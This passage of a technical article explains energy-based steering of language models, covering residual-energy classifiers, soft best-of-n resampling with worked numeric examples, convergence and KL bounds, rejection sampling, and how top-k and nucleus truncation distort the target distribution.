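| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

A classifier trained on books was barely useful on Wikipedia, but training on all three collections almost eliminated the problem. Changing the generator's architecture had a smaller effect. On Wikipedia text, a classifier trained against a convolutional network still detected a small transformer's output with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for one trained against that kind of transformer. The generator's size mattered more than its architecture. *Real or Fake?* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, reports about 65% accuracy on news written by a language model seven times larger than the one used in training.

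The team also tested the classifier on text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Without further training, the classifier's accuracy on unrestricted samples ranged from 55% to 66%, depending on the size of the model. After training on GPT-2's output, its accuracy was at least 99%. GPT-2's text therefore had detectable flaws, but they differed from the ones the classifier had learned. This fits the theorem, in which the ideal energy is $\ln(b(x)/d(x))$ and so changes whenever the base model or the kind of human text changes. If the base model is replaced, its residual energy will probably have to be retrained too.

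### Random text and the symmetric objective

Bakhtin and colleagues found that the same classifiers gave blocks of random text lower energies than real text, which means they mistakenly rated the random text as more human. Replacing words in Wikipedia articles, or swapping neighbouring ones, also lowered the average energy when the change was near either end of the block, where the machine-written tokens had been during training.

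Deng and colleagues explain this by a symmetry in the objective. Swapping the labels "human" and "machine" and reversing the sign of the energy leaves the objective unchanged. A network can therefore do well by learning the features of either human text or the base model's text. They argue that it will learn those of the base model's text, because generated text has a much simpler structure. A network that detects these features finds none in random words, so it assigns the text a low energy.

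The symmetry alone doesn't determine which of the two the network learns. At the optimum, the energy of every text that either source can write is fixed, however the network learned it. The two ways of learning differ in how they treat texts missing from the training data, and on random text the network behaves like a flaw detector. Bakhtin and colleagues also found that most of the generated texts with the highest energies contained repetitions, a typical fault of language models at the time. They did not directly test whether generated text is easier to model, so that part of the explanation remains a plausible conjecture.

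If an energy detects obvious failures but barely distinguishes between other outputs, resampling with it mostly works by rejecting bad candidates. Suppose three of ten candidates contain obvious repetition and the other seven have about the same energy. The procedure avoids the three and picks almost at random among the seven, so it can't identify the best of them.

### Does the base model make up for the mistake?

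Bakhtin and colleagues reply that the energy doesn't need to be accurate on random text, because the base model gives such text so little probability that it remains improbable in the combined distribution. We can check this claim against their figures.

The base model's probabilities at each position sum to one, so its log-probability for a token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,096 averages at most $-\ln 50{,}096$, or −10.8. For 40 such tokens, the average total is at most −433. Deng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.57 for their 12-layer base model on real news, which gives about −115 for 40 tokens. The random block would therefore need an energy about 318 lower than that of the real text to be equally probable under the steered model, whereas the energies in the published examples differ by less than 1.

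Text with just a few wrong words is a harder case. Bakhtin and colleagues took a machine-written continuation of an article about an actor and searched for the word replacements that would fool the classifier most. Changing five words lowered the energy by 0.77, which multiplies the exponential factor by 2.2. The same changes raised the base model's perplexity from 20.77 to 117.30, so the log-probability of the 40 generated tokens fell by about 69, or a factor of $10^{30}$ in probability. Even a single substitution, turning "a degree in drama" into "a degree in edited", increased the exponential factor by only about a third while reducing the base probability roughly 70,000-fold.

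The reply therefore holds comfortably at the usual strength of steering, as long as the energy is used with the base model it was trained on. It becomes weaker as $\lambda$ shrinks, because a smaller $\lambda$ magnifies the energy's errors. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the combined distribution would make the "edited" version about 17 times as probable as the original. The reply also fails for any method that searches for low energy without counting the base probability, as the word replacements did. It doesn't cover fluent falsehoods that the base model readily writes and the classifier rates as human.

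Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a strong base model. If the base model is weak, the classifier can succeed by spotting trivial faults, and good candidates are too rare for resampling to find. Dai and Du make the same point about training, where the network learns little from noise that is easy to tell from real data.

### Energies in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly bases the energy on task success or human preferences, and less often on a comparison with human text. Dai and Du list reward models, learned verifiers and unit tests as the usual choices, and also include the base model's own log-probability. Using this log-probability as the reward produces the whole-text sharpening of Karan and Du, which adds no outside information about quality.

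*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) distinguishes two of these sources. A verifier gives the final yes-or-no judgement of correctness but takes a lot of compute, while a reward model takes little compute but gives a score that may be noisy or badly calibrated. The probability $h(r)$ that a candidate with reward $r$ will pass the verifier connects the two. This suggests using $-\ln h(r)$ as the energy when correctness is the goal. If candidates with a reward of 2 pass 80% of the time and those with a reward of 1 pass 20% of the time, their energies should differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, although the raw rewards differ by only 1. This calibration is important because selecting hard on a flawed reward can make the outputs much worse.

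Other work applies the energy to reasoning. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as the text and scores it by how useful it is for the task. *ETS* (2026) uses "energy" for a different quantity, the average $V$ over possible endings from the exact next-token rule, and high values are desirable. To estimate it with less compute, ETS samples completions from a smaller model and corrects for the difference between the two models.

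Residual energies are still used in a modified form. Dai and Du describe BBox-Adapter, which trains a small language model as the energy for a large one that is available only through a paid interface. BBox-Adapter uses the ranking objective with the large model's answers as noise, so the unknown base probabilities cancel. The positive examples are known correct answers, or answers that people or another AI system rated highly, rather than human text in general. The noise can include outputs of the adapted system, so the classification task gets harder as the energy improves.

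## Drawing candidates and resampling them

Sampling from the combined distribution of a base model and an energy function takes five steps. Deng and colleagues used the same procedure to generate text, apart from the strength setting $\lambda$.

1. Draw $n$ complete texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ independently from the base model.
2. Compute the energy $E(x_i)$ of each one.
3. Give each candidate the weight $w_i = e^{-E(x_i)/\lambda}$.
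4. Divide each weight by the sum of all $n$ weights, so that the results are probabilities.
5. Draw one candidate with these probabilities and return it.

Recent papers call this soft best-of-n sampling. Each answer needs a fresh set of candidates, since several draws from one set would often return the same text. With $n = 1$, the output is an ordinary sample from the base model, and as $n$ grows without limit, the output's distribution approaches the combined distribution.

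### Why the base probability cancels

Step 3 uses only the energy, although the combined distribution also contains the base probability $b(x)$. The reason is that the candidates already come from the base model. In general, candidates come from some proposal distribution $q(x)$, and the right weight is the target's unnormalised probability divided by the proposal's. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, use this general form to make models write sentences with a given grammatical structure:

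$$w(x) = \frac{b(x)\, e^{-E(x)/\lambda}}{q(x)}$$

Dividing by $q(x)$ corrects for how often the proposal generates each text. If $q$ is the base model, $b(x)$ cancels and leaves $e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$. The program then doesn't need the base model's token probabilities, so the method works with models that return only text. Multiplying this weight by $b(x)$ would count the base probability twice and target $b(x)^2 e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$. The partition function also cancels, in step 4.

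If the proposal is closer to the target than the base model is, resampling needs fewer candidates. But the proposal must still give positive probability to every text that has positive probability under the target. Xefteri and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, no number of candidates will recover the missing texts. The top-k restriction violates this condition.

### The four texts with two and with 25 candidates

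Text D in the running example has a base probability of 5% and a target probability of 29.3% at $\lambda = 1$. With two candidates, the procedure can return D only if at least one of them is D.

| Candidate drawn with D | Probability of this pair | Chance of returning D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0500 | 2.718/(2.718 + 0.135) = 0.953 | 0.0476 |
| B | 2 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0300 | 2.718/(2.718 + 0.368) = 0.881 | 0.0264 |
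| C | 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0150 | 2.718/(2.718 + 1) = 0.731 | 0.0110 |
| D | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 |

The products sum to 0.0875, so resampling from two candidates returns D about 8.8% of the time. The resampling step usually selects D when a pair contains it, but about 90% of pairs don't.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives the output probability for any $n$. Each of the $n$ positions is equally likely to supply the answer, so it is enough to take $n$ times the probability that the first candidate is $x$ and wins:

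$$P_n(x) = n\, b(x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(X_2) + \dots + w(X_n)}\right]$$

The average is over the other $n-1$ candidates $X_2, \dots, X_n$, drawn from the base model. The formula gives these results for the four texts:

| Candidates | A | B | C | D | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.337 | 0.224 | 0.088 | 0.95 |
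| 25 | 0.161 | 0.256 | 0.327 | 0.256 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited (target) | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0.24 |

With 25 candidates, D appears in 72% of the sets, and the output is close to the target. D is still the text furthest below its target probability, because it is the one most often missing from the candidates.

### The n-fold limit

The fraction inside the average is never greater than one, so $P_n(x) \le n\,b(x)$, which means that $n$ candidates can raise a text's probability at most $n$-fold. The bound also follows without the formula, because the procedure can return $x$ only if at least one candidate is $x$, and the probability of that is at most $n\,b(x)$. This argument works for any set of texts and any rule for choosing among the candidates. If 1 in 10,000 texts from the base model has some property, then 100 candidates can't raise its frequency above 1%, however good the energy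 function is.

The limit also restricts how far the output can move from the base model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n \,\|\, b) = \sum_x P_n(x) \ln\frac{P_n(x)}{b(x)} \le \sum_x P_n(x) \ln n = \ln n$$

A hundred candidates allow at most 4.6 nats, and each further nat requires $e \approx 2.7$ times as many candidates.

The actual divergence is often much smaller than $\ln n$. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that it never exceeds the target's own divergence from the base model, so too few candidates make the steering weaker than intended, never stronger. They also give an upper bound that a program can estimate from the probabilities $\pi_i$ computed in step 4. It is the average, over many sets of candidates, of

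$$\ln n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \ln \pi_i$$

This quantity is zero when all candidates have equal weights and approaches $\ln n$ when one of them has nearly all the weight. Its average is always less than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats above the target's divergence. For the four texts with two candidates, the output is 0.055 nats from the base model. The estimated bound averages 0.13, the target's divergence is 0.53, and $\ln n$ is 0.69. Phan and colleagues also tested the estimate on a set of eight possible outputs, few enough to calculate the divergence exactly. The estimate stayed close to the true divergence across several strengths of steering.

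### How fast the output approaches the target

The main convergence theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P_n) \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the combined distribution, and CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation divided by their mean, for texts sampled from the base model. CV is zero if every text has the same energy, in which case one candidate is enough, and large if rare texts have very large weights.

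The proof is short. The mean weight is the partition function $Z$. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the formula for $P_n(x)$ gives

$$P_n(x) \ge \frac{n\, b(x)\, w(x)}{w(x) + (n-1)Z}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{p(x)}{P_n(x)} \le 1 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{w(x)}{Z} - 1\right)$$

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the left-hand ratio over texts from the target. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the divergence is at most the logarithm of the average of $w(x)/Z$ under the target. That average is $\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]/Z^2$, which equals $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$.

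In the four-text example, the weights have a mean of 0.464 and a standard deviation of 0.595, so CV² is 1.64. With two candidates, the bound is 0.60 nats and the exact divergence is 0.26 nats. With 25 candidates, the bound is 0.064 nats and the exact divergence is 0.0039 nats.

The bound is much closer to the actual divergence when there are too few candidates. Suppose the base model satisfies a hard constraint 1% of the time, and the procedure returns any candidate if none satisfies it. With 10 candidates, the bound is 2.39 nats and the actual divergence is 2.35. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is 0.094 and the actual divergence is 0.00004. The theorem reliably limits the remaining error, but the bound is a poor estimate of that error once $n$ is large.

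The paper also incorrectly claims a matching lower bound, that the divergence can't in general fall faster than $1/n$. In its example, two texts are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the paper's formula gives divergences of 0.107 nats for $n = 2$ and 0.053 for $n = 4$, but calculating them directly from the exact output probabilities gives 0.030 and 0.0066. The derivation drops a term of order $1/n$, and without it the two output probabilities don't sum to one.

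With that term restored, the relative error of each output probability is approximately

$$\frac{P_n(x)}{p(x)} - 1 \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2 - \frac{w(x)}{Z}\right)$$

These errors average to zero under the target, so they cancel to first order in the KL divergence and leave a remainder proportional to $1/n^2$. For a fixed, finite set of texts, doubling a large $n$ therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The formula also shows which texts are drawn too rarely. For text D, whose weight is 5.86 times the mean, it gives an approximate probability 13% below the target at $n = 25$, close to the exact figure.

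### Stronger steering needs more candidates

A smaller $\lambda$ raises CV². In the four-text example, it goes from 1.64 at $\lambda = 1$ to 7.9 at $\lambda = 0.5$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, CV² approaches 19, which is $1/0.05 - 1$, because the target then consists only of D. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a bound that depends on nothing else about them:

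$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, P_n) \le \frac{1}{n} \sinh^2\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

The function $\sinh^2$ grows exponentially, so the number of candidates needed for a given guarantee rises steeply as $\lambda$ falls.

| $\lambda$ | Candidates that guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 139 |
| 0.2 | about 3,700 |
| 0.1 | about 550,000 |

These are worst cases. If the base model often writes texts with high rewards, far fewer candidates will do.

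The same paper bounds the loss in average reward. For non-negative rewards, the output's average with $n$ candidates falls short of the target's by at most a fraction $M/(M+n)$, where $M + 1$ is the largest possible weight divided by the mean weight. The bound applies to the four texts if their rewards are shifted so that A has 0 and D has 3, which changes neither distribution. $M$ is 4.86 for these texts, so the shortfall is at most 71% with two candidates and 16% with 25. The actual shortfalls are 41% and 5%.

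### Using the candidates to estimate averages

Importance sampling usually has a different purpose. Instead of returning one text, it uses all the weighted candidates to estimate the average of some quantity $f$ under the target, such as the share of texts that mention a price. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) distinguishes two estimators. The plain one divides by the partition function, which has to be known. The self-normalised one divides by the sum of the weights instead:

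$$\hat f = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

If $f$ is 1 for texts with some property and 0 for all others, then $\hat f$ is the probability that step 5 returns a text with that property from this set of candidates. The average of $\hat f$ over all possible candidate sets is the share of the procedure's outputs that have the property. Results about the error of $\hat f$ therefore also apply to resampling.

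### Effective sample size

A set of unequally weighted candidates is less informative than the same number of draws from the target. The effective sample size estimates how many such draws the set is worth:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are the same and is close to 1 when one candidate has nearly all the weight. A set of ten candidates with five copies of A, three of B and one each of C and D has an effective sample size of 3.4. For large sets, the effective sample size approaches $n/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. In this example, that is 38% of $n$.

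The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by setting the variance of the self-normalised estimate equal to the variance of an average over independent draws from the target. The derivation assumes that the quantity being averaged is unrelated to the weights. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) criticises the formula because it doesn't depend on the quantity being averaged or on the candidates themselves, so ten copies of one text, for example, count as ten draws.

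The formula's most serious flaw for steering is that it doesn't account for good texts that were never drawn. If all ten candidates are A, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 10, its highest possible value, even though the set contains none of the texts that the target favours. So while a low value reliably indicates that few candidates matter, a high value may only mean that they are all equally poor.

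### How many candidates a target requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that roughly $e^L$ candidates are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where $L = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b)$ is the KL divergence of the target $p$ from the base model $b$. This holds as long as the logarithm of $p(x)/b(x)$ is usually close to its average, $L$, for texts $x$ drawn from the target.

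A typical text from the target is about $e^L$ times as likely under the target as under the base model. Such texts make up most of the target's probability, so their total probability under the base model is about $e^{-L}$. A program therefore has to draw about $e^L$ candidates, on average, to get one.

With far fewer candidates, the procedure fails almost completely. Suppose $n = e^{L-t}$. The probability that the base model writes a text with $p(x)/b(x)$ above $e^{L-t/2}$ is at most $e^{-(L-t/2)}$, so the chance that any of the $n$ candidates is such a text is at most $e^{-t/2}$. For $t = 6$, or about 400 times too few candidates, at least 95% of the sets contain no text of the kind that makes up most of the target, so resampling can only return a text that is untypical of the target.

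The required number of candidates grows quickly with $L$. In the four-text example, $L = 0.53$ nats and $e^L = 1.7$. $e^L$ is about 150 at 5 nats, 22,000 at 10 nats, and 485 million at 20 nats.

Many older analyses set the sample size from the variance of the weights, which requires about $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$ candidates, never fewer than $e^L$. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate the variance but have less influence on the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two rules for binomial distributions, which count successes in repeated trials. For 100 tokens of two equally likely kinds and a target that uses the first kind 70% of the time, their formulas give about 3,700 candidates by the KL rule and 2.8 million by the variance rule.

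The KL figure is only approximate. In this example the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, so going one standard deviation either side of $L$ gives a range of about 80 to 180,000 candidates. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show that, as problems become harder, estimates of small probabilities converge if and only if $p(x)/b(x)$, for a text drawn from the target, becomes negligible compared with $n$. When the fluctuations in the log ratio have no upper limit, $\ln n$ must exceed $L$ by much more than their usual size.

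For a hard constraint, every permitted text has the same ratio, $1/Z$, and the condition is that the expected number of candidates satisfying the constraint, $nZ$, grows without limit. If the base model satisfies the constraint once in a thousand texts, the chance that no candidate satisfies it is 37% with 1,000 candidates and 0.7% with 5,000.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling also draws texts from the base model, but its output follows the combined distribution exactly. Dai and Du describe the method, which requires a lower bound $E_{\min}$ on the energy. The sampler draws a text, accepts it with probability $e^{-(E(x)-E_{\min})/\lambda}$, and otherwise discards it and draws another.

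In the four-text example, $E_{\min}$ is −1. The program always accepts D and accepts A only 5% of the time. It needs 5.9 draws on average, fewer than the 25 that gave only a close approximation above. Rejection sampling is therefore the better choice when the lowest energy is known and a varying waiting time is acceptable.

When the energy function is a neural network, its lowest value is usually unknown, and a cautious guess increases the number of draws needed. Setting $E_{\min}$ to −5 instead of −1 would raise the average to 320. If the guess is too high, the output no longer follows the target distribution exactly. Resampling needs no lower limit on the energy because it compares the candidates only with one another, and its number of draws is fixed in advance. Quasi-rejection sampling is a compromise that allows the assumed limit to be wrong for some texts.

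### Reranking and best-of-n

Reranking scores a list of candidates and returns the top one. Deng and colleagues note that it has long been used in machine translation and sentence parsing. The best candidate only has to score highest, so the sizes of the differences between scores don't matter. Resampling uses those differences to set the odds of drawing each candidate, so its output has a defined target distribution.

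Best-of-n is reranking applied to independent samples from the base model, and it always returns the candidate with the lowest energy. It is the limit of the five-step procedure as $\lambda$ goes to zero with $n$ fixed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact output probabilities for texts with different energies. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a base-model text has energy at least as high as $x$, and let $F^-(x)$ be the probability that its energy is strictly higher. Then

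$$P_{\text{best}}(x) = F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no candidate is better than $x$, and the second is the probability that every candidate is worse. With 25 candidates, best-of-n returns text D with probability $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%, compared with 26% under resampling at $\lambda = 1$. Best-of-25 almost never returns A or B.

Many papers had put the divergence of best-of-n from the base model at exactly $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The formula assumes that energy is continuous, with no ties. If $U$ is the share of base-model texts that a given text beats, choosing the best of $n$ candidates multiplies that text's probability density by $n U^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over chosen candidates. Since $\ln U$ averages $-1/n$ for those candidates, the divergence is $\ln n + (n-1)(-1/n)$.

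Beirami and colleagues prove that for text this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 for ten candidates and keeps growing as candidates are added. For the four texts with 25 candidates, it gives 2.26 nats when the true value is 2.08. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the base model's most likely text. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can be far too high for short ones. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that tied scores also reduce the divergence. With a pass-or-fail test, for example, adding candidates has almost no effect once nearly every set contains a pass.

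Increasing $n$ does not make best-of-n converge to the combined distribution for a fixed $\lambda$, because $n$ sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the steering. Dai and Du show that for continuous rewards, best-of-n is a combined distribution with $\ln U$ as the reward and $\lambda = 1/(n-1)$, so it depends only on the order of the energies. It is nearly as efficient as possible in the four-text example, where best-of-25 has an average energy of −0.72 at 2.08 nats and the combined distribution at $\lambda = 0.4$ has −0.73 at 2.07 nats. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh base-model answer with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, because each of $n+1$ independent draws without ties is equally likely to be the best. Going from 9 candidates to 99 therefore raises this win rate only from 90% to 99%.

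### The cost of an answer

Resampling and best-of-n both generate $n$ candidates and evaluate the energy of each to produce one answer. For Deng and colleagues' 40-token continuations, 25 candidates require 1,000 generated tokens and 25 passes through the energy network. This takes far less computation than generating the roughly 40,000 endings needed to estimate the exact next-token probabilities in the earlier calculation.

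The candidates don't depend on one another, so a computer can generate and score them in parallel. With enough hardware, the wait is about the time needed to generate the longest candidate and score one, although the total computation is still $n$ times that for a single candidate. If the hardware can't run all the candidates at once, a larger $n$ lengthens the wait. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore considers best-of-n with a varying $n$ unsuitable for tasks such as real-time robot control, which need steady response times. Resampling lets the user keep $n$ fixed and adjust the strength through $\lambda$, within the limit of $\ln n$ nats.

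## What the top-k restriction changes

The convergence results above assume that the candidates come from the unrestricted base model. When Deng and colleagues generated text for human judges, they drew 10,000 candidates per text with a top-k restriction of k = 10, so at each step the model could choose only among its ten most likely tokens. The restriction changes the distribution that the procedure approaches, and drawing more candidates doesn't undo the change.

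### Why restrict the candidates at all

At any position, nearly all of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are wrong. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but together these probabilities can add up to a few per cent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the inflated tail, and notes that users almost always combine sampling with truncation to avoid it.

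The risk of sampling a bad token from the tail grows with length. If each token has a 2% chance of being one, 55% of 40-token continuations contain at least one, and so do 99.4% of 256-token continuations. A set of 25 short candidates would have about 11 without a bad token, but 87% of sets of 25 long candidates would have none. Resampling can only choose among the candidates it has, so it makes sense to exclude tail tokens when generating them.

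Bakhtin and colleagues justify k = 10 by saying that unrestricted sampling gives degenerate sentences in open-ended writing, and they applied the same restriction to the models they compared against. A limited number of candidates can't be the whole reason for it. With a 2% error rate per token, about 4,500 of 10,000 unrestricted 40-token candidates would still be clean. But the energy function would then have to identify and reject the other 5,500, which the restriction makes unnecessary.

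### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes two-token texts. The first token is *a*, *b* or *c*, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After *a*, the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. After *b*, they have probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

With k = 2, the first step keeps a and b, which have a total probability of 0.8, and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. The second step keeps a total probability of 0.75 after a and 0.98 after b. The probability of the most likely text beginning with a therefore rises from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to 0.625 × 0.4/0.75 = 0.333. The probability of the most likely text beginning with b rises from 0.27 to 0.375 × 0.9/0.98 = 0.344.

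| Text | Base model | Top-2 restriction | Probability mass kept | Restricted, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then its likeliest next token | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.299 |
| a, then its second likeliest | 0.175 | 0.292 | 0.600 | 0.262 |
| b, then its likeliest next token | 0.270 | 0.344 | 0.784 | 0.404 |
| b, then its second likeliest | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.784 | 0.036 |
| a or b, then its third likeliest | 0.131 | 0 | – | 0 |
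| c, then anything | 0.200 | 0 | – | 0 |

The top-k restriction removes a third of the base model's probability, including everything after c. It also changes the odds among the remaining texts. The most likely b text was 35% more probable than the most likely a text, and is now only 3% more probable.

If $r(x)$ is the restricted model's probability of a text, resampling with weights $e^{-E(x)}$ approaches a distribution proportional to $r(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$ instead of $b(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$. Suppose the most likely a text has an energy 0.1 lower than the most likely b text. Under the distribution proportional to $b(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$, the b text is still 22% more probable than the a text, but the restricted procedure returns the a text more often, however many candidates it draws.

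### The correcting weight

The general rule for importance weights shows how to repair the odds. Let $m_t$ be the probability mass that the restriction keeps at position $t$, and let $m(x)$ be the product of these masses along the text. Each surviving token's probability is divided by $m_t$, so

$$r(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{b(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{m_t} = \frac{b(x)}{m(x)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{b(x)\,e^{-E(x)/\lambda}}{r(x)} = m(x)\,e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$$

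The correct weight is the usual one multiplied by $m(x)$. In the example, $m(x)$ is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for texts that begin with a and 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 for texts that begin with b. When all energies are equal, the surviving texts have their original proportions, with the b text 35% more probable than the a text (last column of the table). This distribution is the globally normalised version of top-k that Gareev and colleagues studied. Its normalising constant is the total base probability of the surviving texts, which is 0.669 here.

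The formula also shows that the uncorrected procedure divides by $m(x)$, which has the same effect as adding $\ln m(x)$ to the energy at $\lambda = 1$. This extra energy is −0.51 for the a texts and −0.24 for the b texts. It is lowest for texts that pass through positions where the model spread its probability over many tokens and the restriction removed a lot of it, so the procedure unintentionally favors those texts.

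Computing $m(x)$ is easy for anyone with access to the token probabilities, but its values become very uneven as texts get longer. Suppose the kept mass at each position is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, independently of the other positions. The number of candidates equivalent to one draw from the target, $1 + \mathrm{CV}^2$, is then 0.53/0.49 ≈ 1.08 for a single position. These factors multiply across positions. Over 40 tokens the product is about 23, so a large set of candidates is worth about 4% of its size before the energy has any effect. Over 160 tokens it is about 280,000, and one candidate in a set of 10,000 will often have most of the weight.

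Under the same assumption, the KL divergence of the restricted model from the base model, which is the average of $-\ln m(x)$ over restricted texts, is 16 nats for 40 tokens. Resampling from 10,000 candidates can add at most $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats of steering, measured from the restricted model, so the top-k setting can move the output further than the energy does.

### Texts that cannot come back

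No weight can restore a text that the restriction removed, an error that Xefteri and colleagues call a false zero.

Losing texts from the proposal limits accuracy. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) introduced the quasi-rejection sampler mentioned earlier and an upper bound on the total variation distance between its output and the target. If the proposal can produce every text that the target can, the bound falls to zero as the sampler becomes more selective. Otherwise it falls only to the target's probability of the missing texts. Any method that draws from restricted candidates is at least this far from the target, because it gives those texts zero probability. In the two-token example with equal energies, this minimum distance is 0.331.

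The floor depends on the energy as well as on the base model. Suppose every text that begins with c has an energy of −2 and all others have zero. The combined distribution would start with c 65% of the time, and the missing texts would have a total probability of 0.71. The restriction does the most damage when the energy raises the probability of texts that the base model rarely produces, which is often the reason for steering.

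Estimates of the partition function are wrong for the same reason. Here the true value is 2.28, but averaging $e^{-E}$ over restricted candidates gives 1, since none of them begins with c. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, need the partition function to train a model towards the combined distribution for mathematical reasoning. They estimate it from 24 samples per prompt, drawn without truncation to avoid adding this bias.

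The top-k restriction can also rule out most human writing. If people choose a token outside the model's ten most likely just 10% of the time, 98.5% of 40-token human passages contain at least one such token. The restricted model gives these tokens zero probability, so a single one in the test data makes its perplexity infinite. In their 2023 work on text metrics, Ji and colleagues say perplexity can't be used to judge truncated sampling because truncation narrows the range of possible texts. So the perplexities Deng and colleagues report describe the unrestricted combined distribution, while their human ratings describe text from the restricted one.

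### A residual energy meets restricted candidates

Deng and colleagues trained their residual energy on unrestricted samples and then applied it to restricted ones. With the ideal energy, $e^{-E(x)} = d(x)/b(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the distribution of human text, so the procedure approaches

$$r(x)\,e^{-E(x)} = \frac{b(x)}{m(x)} \cdot \frac{d(x)}{b(x)} = \frac{d(x)}{m(x)}$$

for the surviving texts, up to rescaling. Even a perfect energy would therefore not give human text. Part of what it learned is to penalise the tail, which the restriction has already removed.

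It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Bakhtin and colleagues found that their classifier, without any training on GPT-2's output, did better on GPT-2's top-k samples than on its unrestricted ones. This is evidence against the concern that a classifier trained on unrestricted text would fail to detect the flaws of restricted text.

| GPT-2 size (parameters) | Accuracy on top-k samples | Accuracy on unrestricted samples |
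|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 93.3% | 66.0% |
| 380 million | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 762 million | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.2% | 61.3% |

A much simpler detector, trained on word frequencies in GPT-2's output, showed the same pattern. For the largest model, it scored 94.4% on top-k text and 77.3% on unrestricted text. Top-k text probably uses a narrower and more regular vocabulary, so it is easier to detect by counting words even if it reads better. The energy therefore still carries information about restricted candidates, but this doesn't mean it ranks them correctly against one another.

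Training a new energy on restricted samples would remove the mismatch in the formula. It would also make the classifier's task too easy, because any passage with a token outside the top ten must be human-written. The network could score well by learning little more than the cutoff.

### Nucleus sampling and lower temperature

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. The number of tokens kept varies with the model's confidence. In the example with $p = 0.7$, it keeps two tokens at the first step and after *a*, but only one after *b*.

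Nucleus sampling keeps at least $p$ of the probability at each step, so the correcting weight for a text of $T$ tokens is at least $p^T$. With $p = 0.95$, the weights of two 40-token texts can differ by a factor of at most 7.8, much less than is possible under top-k. At 256 tokens, the possible factor is about 500,000. If nucleus sampling cuts close to 5% of the probability at every step, 87% of the base model's own 40-token samples contain a token that it excludes.

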